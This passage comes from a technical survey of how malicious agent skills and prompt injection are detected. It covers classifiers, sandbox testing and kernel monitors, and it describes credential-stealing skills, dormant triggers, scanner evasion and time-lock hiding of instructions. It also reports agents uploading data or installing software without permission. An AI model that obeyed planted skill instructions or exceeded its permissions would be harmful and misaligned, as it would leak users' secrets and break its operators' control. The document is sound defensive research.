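*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) re-evaluated fifteen such classifiers. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, with no attacks present. AgentDojo, which covers work such as banking and email, gave 339 outputs, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, gave 1,533. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, replayed the calls, and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected.

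At the classifiers' default thresholds, false-positive rates on the harmless outputs ranged from 0% to 93.1%. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password update. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Because a task involves several outputs, these false positives would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

The table shows five of the fifteen. The last three columns give recall with the threshold set so that the classifier flags 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks planted in emails, tables and programming answers.

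| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

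A high score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of a high score on another. PIGuard was the best on BIPIA but among the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, although not on the attacks in Liu's main test. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Its training data included neither benchmark, but it did include attacks planted in documents and tool outputs.

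The form of the training texts seems to matter more than the wording of the attacks. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the tool outputs containing the nine missing from its training data. The results of Guo and colleagues are consistent with this. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 31% of their harmless skills, compared with at most 0.6% of Liu's harmless tool outputs.

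False-positive rates were more consistent across benchmarks than recall was. Classifiers that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. Developers can therefore get some idea of a classifier's false-positive rate by running it on harmless outputs from their own agent, without collecting any attacks.

Liu also gave two general-purpose models both the tool output and the user's request. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than the best classifiers did. All these scanners would probably have lower recall in real use, because the attacks were fixed texts and Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test.

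### What no reading of a file can settle

Whether a skill does harm can depend on facts that are not in its files, so a scanner that reads only the files can misclassify the skill even if it interprets every sentence correctly.

A skill may direct the agent to a web page for current settings or instructions. A scanner can read the page during the scan, but the page's owner can change it afterwards without touching the skill. An MCP server can also change the tool descriptions it sends. Song and colleagues suggest repeating their check whenever a tool's definition changes, but this helps only if the defender notices the change before the agent uses the tool.

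A scanner has access to a skill's advertised purpose, but not to the requests that users will make later. Suppose the SKILL.md file of a document-management skill contains an instruction to upload a folder to shared storage. The same instruction produces a correct upload if the user wants to publish the folder, and a leak if the user only wanted a spelling check.

Skills that are harmless alone can leak data when an agent loads them together. For example, one skill may collect account settings in a file, and another may send project files, including that one, to a web service. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner examines each skill in isolation and does not address attacks that span several skills. Checking all combinations in advance is impractical because the 134,934 skills they scanned form about 9.1 billion pairs.

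**The model and its permissions.** In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the same attacks succeeded far more often with some models than with others. The agent's permissions matter as much. An agent without network access cannot send the invoice skill's request, and one without access to cloud credentials has none to attach. A scanner can assume the worst case, a model that follows the malicious instructions and has full permissions, but many harmless skills would then look dangerous too.

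### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two theoretical results limit what can be detected by reading. The older one concerns computer viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no procedure can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. If one existed, a program could run it on itself and infect others only if the answer was "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong.

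The proof assumes that the procedure must be right about every possible program and that a program can run the procedure on itself. It applies to skills that can contain arbitrary scripts. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this kind of argument to harmful instructions in text, for an idealised reader that follows them exactly.

These theoretical limits do not determine how often a scanner errs on published skills. Cohen himself pointed out that, for any particular virus, a suitable scheme can detect it. Evans (2017) also argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the theory leaves room for methods that work well in practice.

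*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A harmful instruction hidden in such a puzzle looks like innocent text to a filter that lacks the time to solve it, but the model has enough time to recover the instruction and follow it.

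This theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- The model is one that the researchers constructed to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived. They also prove versions for stronger filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. The theorems show that no filter of this kind can protect every possible model, but not that a filter must fail for current models or that a scanner must fail if its model is as capable as the agent's.

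Both results have counterparts for monitoring an agent's actions, so neither is a reason to expect monitoring to succeed where reading the text fails. Cohen extended his argument to detecting viruses by their behaviour. A virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs, and even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check a model's output. For every model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. An agent's proposed tool calls are model outputs, so the theorem also applies to monitors that judge them.

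Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule without error if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids, and if the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time. A fixed list of forbidden actions meets the first condition.

Rules about secrets are harder to check than rules against specific actions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. He proves that no procedure can confirm every program that breaks this rule, or every program that obeys it, even with unlimited time to read and run the code. Watching a program reveals every violation of a rule against a specific action, but no period without violations proves that none will follow.

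In the invoice example, a monitor could reliably block requests to any address outside an approved list if every request passes through it. But to enforce a rule against sending data that the user's task does not require, the monitor would have to judge what the task requires, as the scanner did.

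## Running a suspect skill in a sandbox before release

When a tester runs the invoice skill in a sandbox, the recording shows whether the agent tried to send out the user's cloud credentials, so the tester does not have to predict it.

Researchers tested other kinds of add-on this way before agent skills existed. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early examples. In 2014, Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions on web pages designed to trigger malicious behavior, and in 2020, SkillExplorer ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills.

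### The steps of a test

The tester starts with a disposable machine, usually a container, which has its own files and only limited access to the host computer. Liu and colleagues gave each container 2 GB of memory and a time limit of 60 seconds. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed 300 seconds.

The tester then plants fake credentials where an agent would normally find real ones. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different marker value, called a canary, in the fake credentials for every run. If the canary turns up in an outgoing request, the tester can tell which skill leaked it and in which run. The tester still has to check where the request was going, because a deployment skill has to send its credentials to the cloud provider. A canary also can't detect a skill that makes an agent insert biased content into its answers, because no secret leaves the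 machine.

The tasks should read like ordinary user requests, such as "format these three invoices". Zhao and colleagues base their tasks on a static scanner's findings. If the scanner reports that a skill may read a private login key and send it out, they put a fake key in the usual folder and ask for something that would normally require the key, such as work on a private code repository.

An agent then carries out the tasks with the skill installed. Running only the bundled scripts would leave the instructions in SKILL.md untested, and that file contained 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

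During the run, monitoring software records the processes that start, the files that the agent opens or changes, and the network traffic. Truong-Le and colleagues also compare the machine's files before and after the run and keep the agent's messages. They treat these messages with caution, because an agent's claim that it refused to send credentials does not show that the skill contains an instruction to send them. They therefore look for a matching passage in the skill's files.

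A recorded event may have nothing to do with the skill, since an agent might open the same file without it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, therefore run each task four times: with and without the skill, and with and without a decoy, such as a credential that the task does not need. For the invoice skill, the four runs might go like this:

| | No credentials on the machine | Fake credentials added |
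|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | The agent formats the invoices | The agent formats the invoices |
| With the skill | The agent also sends them for a "format check" | The agent also sends them, with the credentials attached |

The agent makes the outgoing request only when it runs with the skill, so the skill caused it. Li and colleagues report a violation if the agent completed the action, a passage in the skill explains it, and the advertised task does not require it.

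On skills from MalSkillBench, Li and colleagues' method had a recall of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Skill Vetter, which has a language model read the whole skill without running it, did about as well, with 98.7% and 3.9%. Running the skill helped on malicious skills altered to evade scanners. Skill Vetter's recall fell to 22% or less on all four sets of these, while Li and colleagues' method stayed at 76% or more.

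### A funnel from 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues copied two public skill registries in January 2026 and used a sandbox to find malicious skills in them. They ran only the skills that a static scan had flagged, because running every skill would have been expensive.

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 4.4% |
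| Showed a suspicious event in the sandbox | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The static scan combined fixed patterns with a language model that read SKILL.md. In the sandbox, the researchers ran each flagged skill three to five times with varied inputs. Suspicious events included sending fake credentials to an outside address, contacting an undocumented domain and gaining unexpected administrator rights. Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills and confirmed a skill only if both considered it at least probably malicious. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed skills.

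Most of the 605 suspected skills that human reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and penetration-testing programs, whose normal work looks suspicious. Without this review, a sandbox that reported every suspicious event as an attack would have raised almost four false alarms for each confirmed malicious skill.

The figure of 157 confirmed skills is a minimum. Two researchers read 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that the test had not confirmed. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, conditions that the 60-second runs had not met. If that share held for all 4,130, about 3,850 more skills would be suspect, roughly 25 times the confirmed number.

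This estimate is hard to accept as a count of malicious skills, because a condition in a skill does not prove harm until someone establishes what it triggers. Also, only 4.9% of the sample was legitimate security tools, whereas the benign tools among the 605 rejected skills alone make up more than 7% of the 4,130.

The funnel also excluded 94,093 skills from sandbox runs because the static scan had not flagged them. Pandey and colleagues avoided this gap by choosing 6,309 marketplace listings for sandbox runs without first checking them for signs of danger. They combined static and sandbox evidence and classified about one listing in twenty as a threat. They then read 140 randomly chosen benign-rated listings in full and found no missed threats, so probably fewer than 2.1% of the benign verdicts are wrong. More than 100 of the roughly 6,000 benign verdicts could still be missed threats.

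### Deriving tasks from a skill's risks

A generic task may never reach the harmful part of a skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by choosing tasks for each skill. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools it may use, the files or accounts it may touch and the known attack patterns it resembles. The model uses this profile to write plausible user requests that involve the risky parts of the skill, and to specify which files must be on the machine. The profile does not establish whether the skill is malicious.

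For example, a skill for organising files might send some of them away "for review". This would look harmless if the folder held holiday photographs. Lan and Xiao's method would add a file of login data and then ask the agent to organise the folder.

Test runs often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing file or a script without permission to run. When this happens, a language model diagnoses the problem, corrects the setup and repeats the run, up to a fixed limit. If a skill needs an application that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the method provides a stand-in that records the commands it receives.

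The method then gives one of four verdicts:

- Benign executed: the agent completed the task without harmful side effects.
- Harmful blocked: the agent found harmful behaviour and refused to carry it out.
- Harmful executed: the agent carried out a harmful action.
- Uncertain: the record is incomplete or does not support a confident judgement.

Both "harmful" verdicts mark the skill as malicious. In one test, a skill for preparing reports included a script that would have sent the agent's login file to an outside address. The agent read the script, recognised the theft and refused to run it, so the verdict was "harmful blocked". This verdict depends on the agent's reading of the code, so the method works partly as a language-model scanner.

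Lan and Xiao compared the method with six static scanners on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills for OpenClaw.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aguara | 64% | 14% |
| Semgrep, general rules | 0% | 2% |
| Semgrep, rules adapted to skills | 34% | 0% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% |

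Runtime Skill Audit classified 90% of the skills correctly. Lan and Xiao report 77% accuracy for the best static scanner, SkillScanner, although its recall and false-positive rate imply 79%. The lead is substantial either way, but with so few skills, Runtime Skill Audit's exact rates are uncertain. Its 95% confidence intervals are about 76% to 94% for recall and 3% to 19% for the false-positive rate.

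In a second experiment, Lan and Xiao repeatedly altered 20 malicious skills to get them past static scanners. Within two rounds, SkillScanner and Aguara detected none of them, while Runtime Skill Audit still detected at least 19. The test was harder for the static scanners because the researchers used their scores to select the altered versions. An attacker who adapted skills to the sandbox test might have evaded it more often.

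### Scoring the evidence from a run

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much sandbox evidence adds to reading a skill's files. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system and held back 140 (80 malicious and 60 harmless) for the final test. The malicious skills came from MalSkillBench and a Datadog collection. Many of the harmless ones came from a curated public list, and the researchers did not check them independently.

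They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 93% (68 of the 73 flagged skills were malicious), and its recall was 85%. Its F1 score, which is low if either precision or recall is low, was 0.89.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
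|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco, static | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco, with model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The YARA rules and Cisco's model-assisted scanner did no better than a scanner that flagged every skill in this set, which would have an F1 of 0.73. The comparison does not show how much of the full system's lead comes from the sandbox, because the full system also used a larger language model (122 billion parameters, against 8 billion for Cisco's scanner).

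On the first section's invented registry, where malicious skills are much rarer, the full system's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.04.

#### How the score works

The sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, was told to treat each skill as untrusted. It carried out the safe steps, skipped the dangerous ones, and recorded what it had skipped and why. Much of the evidence therefore concerns actions the agent did not take, which count for less in the scoring than observed actions.

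Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The system then multiplies these points according to the quality of the evidence:

| Evidence for the pattern | Multiplier | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about security with no specific source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| A weak supporting sign, not observed in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 |
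| An intended action with little support, not carried out | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| An intended action traced to a specific passage, command or path | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous action traced to the skill and blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| An action observed in the run | 1.00 | None |
| An observed action that several independent records support | 1.15 | None |

No pattern can score more than 100. The system combines the pattern scores as follows:

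S = min(100, highest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + bonus)

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on the number of independent groups of evidence. It does not apply if the agent carried out a malicious action.

Suppose a run produces three patterns. The agent blocked a high-severity action that came from the skill, which gives 100 × 0.85 = 85. A medium-severity action traced to a specific command gives 70 × 0.70 = 49, and a low-severity pattern with weak support gives 40 × 0.50 = 20. With a bonus of 5, the score is 85 + 0.1 × (49 + 20) + 5 = 96.9, far above the threshold of 35. Averaging the three patterns would give only about 51, because the less severe findings would lower the score.

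Truong-Le and colleagues call the score a heuristic, not a probability, and did not test how much the results depend on the numbers they chose. A language model gives the final verdict based on the score, the static alerts and the skill's content, and it can overrule the score. One harmless research skill scored 27.5, below the threshold, but the model classed it as malware, citing a software vendor's installation command and the skill's use of an access key.

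#### What each kind of evidence added

To separate the effects of the evidence, the researchers gave the same language-model system four different combinations of it.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static evidence | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
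| Content and both kinds of evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence increased both recall and the number of false positives. With static evidence alone, the system flagged only 3 harmless skills, compared with 21 when it also had sandbox evidence, but it missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones.

Adding static evidence to sandbox evidence caught five more malicious skills, without missing any that sandbox evidence alone had caught or raising new false alarms. This gain is less certain than the one from the sandbox, because five changes all in the same direction would occur about one time in sixteen even if static evidence made no real difference.

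### The same skill with different agents

*AgentTrap* shows how much the result of a run depends on the agent. Each of its 91 malicious tasks pairs an ordinary user request with a skill that contains an attack. The paper tested models on these tasks both in a minimal setup with only a few simple tools and inside agent products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | No attack observed | Inconclusive |
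|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

"No attack observed" combines two of the benchmark's labels, neither of which counts as a successful defence. One covers runs in which the agent never reached the attack, and the other covers runs that reached the relevant steps but contained neither harm nor a refusal.

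Without these labels, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could give the misleading impression that Claude Code made the model less safe. Attacks succeeded almost twice as often in Claude Code as in the minimal setup, but the model also blocked almost twice as many. In the minimal setup, 42 runs showed neither an attack nor a refusal, while in Claude Code none did. The rise for Claude Haiku is hard to interpret because more than half of its runs in the minimal setup were inconclusive.

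The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the stored preferences of an invented solo developer who dislikes security checks and confirmation requests. Blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, and successful ones from 33 to 31. *AgentTrap* presents this as evidence that the user's environment matters, but changes this small could be ordinary variation between runs.

The choice of test agent affects which skills a marketplace would release. If a tester counted only completed attacks, 58 of the 91 malicious tasks would pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but only 16 with Kimi K2.6 in the minimal setup. A cautious agent's refusals protect its own user but not someone who later runs the skill with a more compliant model. A tester can count refusals as evidence against the skill, as Lan and Xiao do, or also test with a model that refuses less often.

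### Why a clean run does not prove a skill harmless

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues set out a rule with three outcomes for checking a static scanner's finding in a sandbox:

- Confirmed: the agent reached the suspicious operation, and the records show the predicted harm, such as a canary in an outgoing request.
- Refuted: the agent reached the operation under complete monitoring, and the predicted harm did not occur.
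- Inconclusive: the agent did not reach the operation, refused to use the skill or ran out of time, or the records are incomplete.

If the agent formats the invoices but never reaches the "format check", the outcome is inconclusive. A test with only two possible verdicts would probably pass the skill. Even a "refuted" verdict covers only one finding, and a skill may have several.

Zhao and colleagues used a static scanner to examine 66,157 skills from ClawHub, then ran the 2,473 it selected in a sandbox. They reviewed the static and sandbox evidence by hand and confirmed 627 skills as malicious.

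#### Behaviour that the test does not trigger

A skill may do harm only for certain requests, on certain dates or after several sessions. Liu and colleagues read a sample of 413 unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% contained attacks that needed more than one session. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a malicious update passed a sandbox test without an alert and then carried out its attack in ordinary use.

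It can take many test runs to trigger a harmful instruction that rarely takes effect. Suppose an instruction takes effect in 5% of ordinary tasks. The chance that at least one of n independent test tasks triggers it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is only 23% for five tasks and reaches 95% at 59. *Beyond Prompt Injection* reports that each sandbox test of a long document took an average of 112.8 seconds, 6.3 times as long as a static review, and cost about $0.007 in model fees. At that rate, 59 tests would take almost two hours and cost about 41 cents per skill.

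Tasks derived from a skill's risks should need fewer runs because they test the suspicious parts. But they can cover only the risks identified in the profile, so a trigger the language model misses when reading the skill may also go untested.

#### Missing accounts and permissions

A skill that steals email cannot do so in a sandbox without a mailbox, so the test may miss it. Mock applications partly solve this problem, but they may not respond as the real service would.

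The result of a sandbox run can also depend on the permissions the sandbox grants. Hossain and colleagues ran an update skill from ClawHub in a sandbox with Claude Sonnet as the agent. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner had both flagged the skill, but the agent went ahead with the installation without asking the user. The installation failed only because the sandbox did not grant administrator rights. Hossain and colleagues conclude that it would have succeeded on the many automated build systems that grant these rights without a password.

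A tester can give the sandbox agent broad permissions and a full set of fake accounts to expose more harmful behaviour, but the result then applies to a worst case.

#### Variation between runs

An agent may take different steps when it repeats a task with the same skill. It may follow a harmful instruction in SKILL.md in one run and skip it in the next because it found a shorter way to finish. A language model that judges the records can also reach different conclusions from the same ones.

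Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, so their results do not show how often a second run would have changed the verdict. Repeating the same task would measure this variation but would not reveal a trigger that depends on a different request or account.

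## Watching processes, files and network connections while the agent works

A sandbox recording covers one agent with one set of fake accounts. A monitor can make the same kind of recording on the user's machine during real work, and may also be able to stop a theft before the data leaves the machine. The monitors in this section work at the operating system level, so they do not depend on what the agent reports about its actions.

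### System calls and eBPF

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the disk and the network. An ordinary program must make a system call to the kernel each time it uses either one. On Linux, for example, `openat` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection, `sendto` sends data and `execve` starts a program. One tool call that runs a script can lead to thousands of system calls, because the script and every program it starts make their own.

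The agent's log is much less detailed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that the log's smallest unit is a single action. If a script reads the user's login keys and uploads them, the log shows one command, but not which files the script read or which server it contacted.

A technology called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without any change to the kernel's code. Before a program loads, a component called the verifier checks it and rejects it if it might run forever or access memory outside its bounds. An accepted program then runs whenever the kernel reaches a particular point, called a hook. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, distinguishes three kinds of hook that matter for security:

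| Hook | When the program runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Security Module (LSM) hook | Before a sensitive operation completes | Record or refuse the operation |
| Tracepoint | At fixed points in the kernel | Record the event |
| Kprobe | At a chosen kernel function | Record the event |

The programs can also store information between events. Galletta gives the example of an intruder who reads a login key, connects to another machine on the usual remote-login port and then runs a command. Many legitimate services do each of these things, so a rule against any one of them would block those services too. Galletta's system, BPFence, records that a process has read a key and made the connection, and kills the process only if it then tries to start a program. Of two widely used eBPF tools, Falco only raises alerts on single events, and Tetragon can block an event but cannot take earlier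 ones into account.

### What the invoice skill leaves in the log

Suppose the developer's agent follows the invoice skill and sends an invoice for its "format check" with the cloud credentials attached. The next day, the developer asks the agent to publish the company's website, and a legitimate deployment skill uses the same credentials to upload the files. A monitor might record these events:

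| Event | Invoice skill | Deployment skill |
|---|---|---|
| Program started | `curl`, a transfer tool | `curl` |
| File opened | Cloud credentials | Cloud credentials |
| Connection made | Outside server, port 443 | Outside server, port 443 |
| Data sent | 48 kilobytes, encrypted | 52 kilobytes, encrypted |

The two servers have different addresses, but the difference helps only if someone has already listed the approved addresses. Even then, a cloud provider may host many customers behind the same addresses. Encryption hides the content, so the log shows how much data left the machine but not what it was.

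This difference between an event and its purpose is called the semantic gap. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes enforcement based only on system calls as "semantically blind". It also warns that checking only a tool call's stated purpose is not enough, because the tool may do other things once it starts.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* detection rule raises a high-severity alert when an AI tool such as Claude, Codex or Cursor opens or changes sensitive files such as credential stores. Elastic warns that ordinary development work may also trigger it. The rule runs every five minutes, so an alert may arrive after the data has left the machine.

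An agent may also do things its task does not require even when no attacker is involved. Bühler and colleagues recorded agents working on 77 tasks. Among the tasks that an agent solved correctly in all three runs, 18% also involved unrelated activity. They also cite a case, disclosed by OpenAI, that would look much like theft in a system log. An agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission so that it could cite a web address.

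Fixed rules can still catch many attacks. In a separate test with malicious skills, Bühler and colleagues applied general rules to the system calls and detected four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. With so few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 6%, and it could be higher for work that regularly needs credentials.

### AgentSight: linking events to the model's replies

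*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to close the semantic gap by recording both the agent's system activity and its exchanges with its model. Most agents send prompts to a remote model over an encrypted connection. Without changing the agent's code, AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library on the user's machine, where they copy prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. Other eBPF programs record the files, connections and new processes of the agent and its descendants.

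AgentSight uses three clues to link a model's reply to later events:

- The process that caused the event descends from the agent.
- The event occurred shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task. The invoice skill's record would contain the user's request for formatted invoices, the model's upload command, the opening of the credentials file and the network connection. The deployment skill's record would contain similar events but begin with a request to publish a website.

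Zheng and colleagues tested this on one prompt injection attack. An agent building a software project read a web page with a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. One case is not enough to measure recall or the false-positive rate. AgentSight also reports attacks without blocking them, because its analysis runs in the background while the agent continues.

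The researchers measured the delay on three tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% |

The average increase was 2.9%. Because a model's response time varies between runs, differences of one to four seconds may be partly due to chance. The figures also exclude the price of the second model's analysis.

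### ClawLess: rules fixed in advance

Another approach is to prohibit dangerous actions regardless of why the agent attempts them. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every agent will eventually become malicious, so its rules must hold without the agent's cooperation. An operator writes the rules in a formal language, and a logic solver checks whether a proposed configuration obeys them. A compiler then translates the rules into checks on system calls. The compiler has to account for calls that overlap, such as `open` and `openat`, and for calls that need several permissions. For example, `sendfile` can copy a file straight into a network connection, so it needs permission to read the file and to write to the connection.

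One rule in ClawLess concerns an agent that reads a sensitive file f and could send data through a connection s:

Read ∈ P(f, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(s, Agent))

Here P is the set of the agent's permissions, t is the time of the read, and □ means "at all later times". Under this rule, once the agent has read the file, it may no longer send anything through the connection. Another rule lets the agent refer to a credential but not read its content.

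Either rule would stop the theft in the invoice example, but the first would also break deployments where the agent reads the credentials itself. If that rule covered every outside connection, it would also cut the agent off from a remotely hosted model. The second rule is meant to keep credentials usable, but Lu and colleagues do not explain which component would read a credential and pass it to the cloud provider. They report no measurements of security or speed.

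ClawLess runs the agent on gVisor, a layer that handles system calls in place of the main kernel. ClawLess's example code attaches its checks to a tracepoint. According to Galletta, a program attached to a tracepoint cannot block a system call, so gVisor presumably has to do the blocking.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision about purpose to the user, who marks every listed file as "allow", "deny" or "no egress" before each task. "No egress" lets the agent read the file, but then blocks network access for the agent and any process that receives data from the agent through the supported channels. The developer could mark the credentials "no egress" before formatting invoices and "allow" before deploying the website. The system behaved correctly in all 570 runs of 19 security tests, but it does not protect files the user has not listed.

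How much kernel monitoring slows a program depends on what the program does. For programs that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden caused a slowdown of 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. The physical machine was much faster, so the delay for each operation was a larger share of the total time. An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, which makes such delays less noticeable. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a slowdown of 1.9% when replaying an agent's tool calls under 32 rules, and up to 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.2% to 3.5% for a system that traces how data passes between processes and files but does not block anything.

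### The AARM specification's argument

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies what a system for checking agents' actions should do. The specification distinguishes actions by the information needed to judge them:

| Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|
| Always forbidden | Deleting a production database |
| Normally allowed, but wrong in context | Emailing an outside address after reading customer records |
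| Normally forbidden, but right in context | Deleting test records at the user's request |
| Impossible to judge yet | Changing credentials at an unusual time for no clear reason |

Errico argues that a kernel monitor can reliably enforce only the absolute prohibitions. It can block access to a known malicious address or a sensitive file, but it cannot determine whether an action fits the user's request, because it doesn't have that request. A kernel monitor alone therefore cannot meet the specification. Errico recommends it as a second line of defence beneath a system that does have the request, because the kernel is very hard for an agent to bypass.

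ActPlane provides some evidence on how often context matters. Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected the rules that 64 software projects had written for their agents and found 1,127 whose violation would show up in system activity or file contents. Only 26% of these rules specified everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9% depended on the current task. Errico's objection applies most strongly to that 9%, because an operator can write down facts about a project in advance. These were ordinary development rules, though, and rules for detecting attacks may depend on the current task more often.

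BPFence and ContractWarden both enforce rules about combinations of actions, so Errico's claim that kernel monitoring cannot judge whether a combination breaks a policy is too strong. But neither can determine whether a user's task requires a combination that the rules forbid.

### Argus: a kernel monitor with a model as auditor

Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe Argus, which gives a kernel monitor access to the user's request. It works in five steps:

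1. Argus copies the agent's messages to its model before encryption. It accepts text as the user's request only if the same text arrived through a trusted channel, such as the keyboard. A web page or tool output therefore cannot pass as the user's words.
2. A language model lists the files and servers that the request names and the operations it asks for. Argus discards any entry that the user's exact words do not support.
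3. eBPF programs monitor the agent and all its descendants. They pause actions that could do damage outside the task, such as sending data, changing files outside the working folder or deleting files that existed before the session. File reads go ahead without a pause.
4. Argus compares a paused action with the permissions, first by exact name and then by the file's true location. If neither check approves the action, a separate model acts as auditor. It receives the request, the action, the chain of processes behind it and any sensitive files that the agent has read. It can approve the action only with a confidence of at least 0.7.
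5. If Argus rejects the action, it kills only the process responsible and that process's descendants. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Argus also marks any process that reads a credential, and it carries the mark through files, pipes and new processes. A marked process can send data without an audit only to servers that the user named, so general approval of a server is no longer enough.

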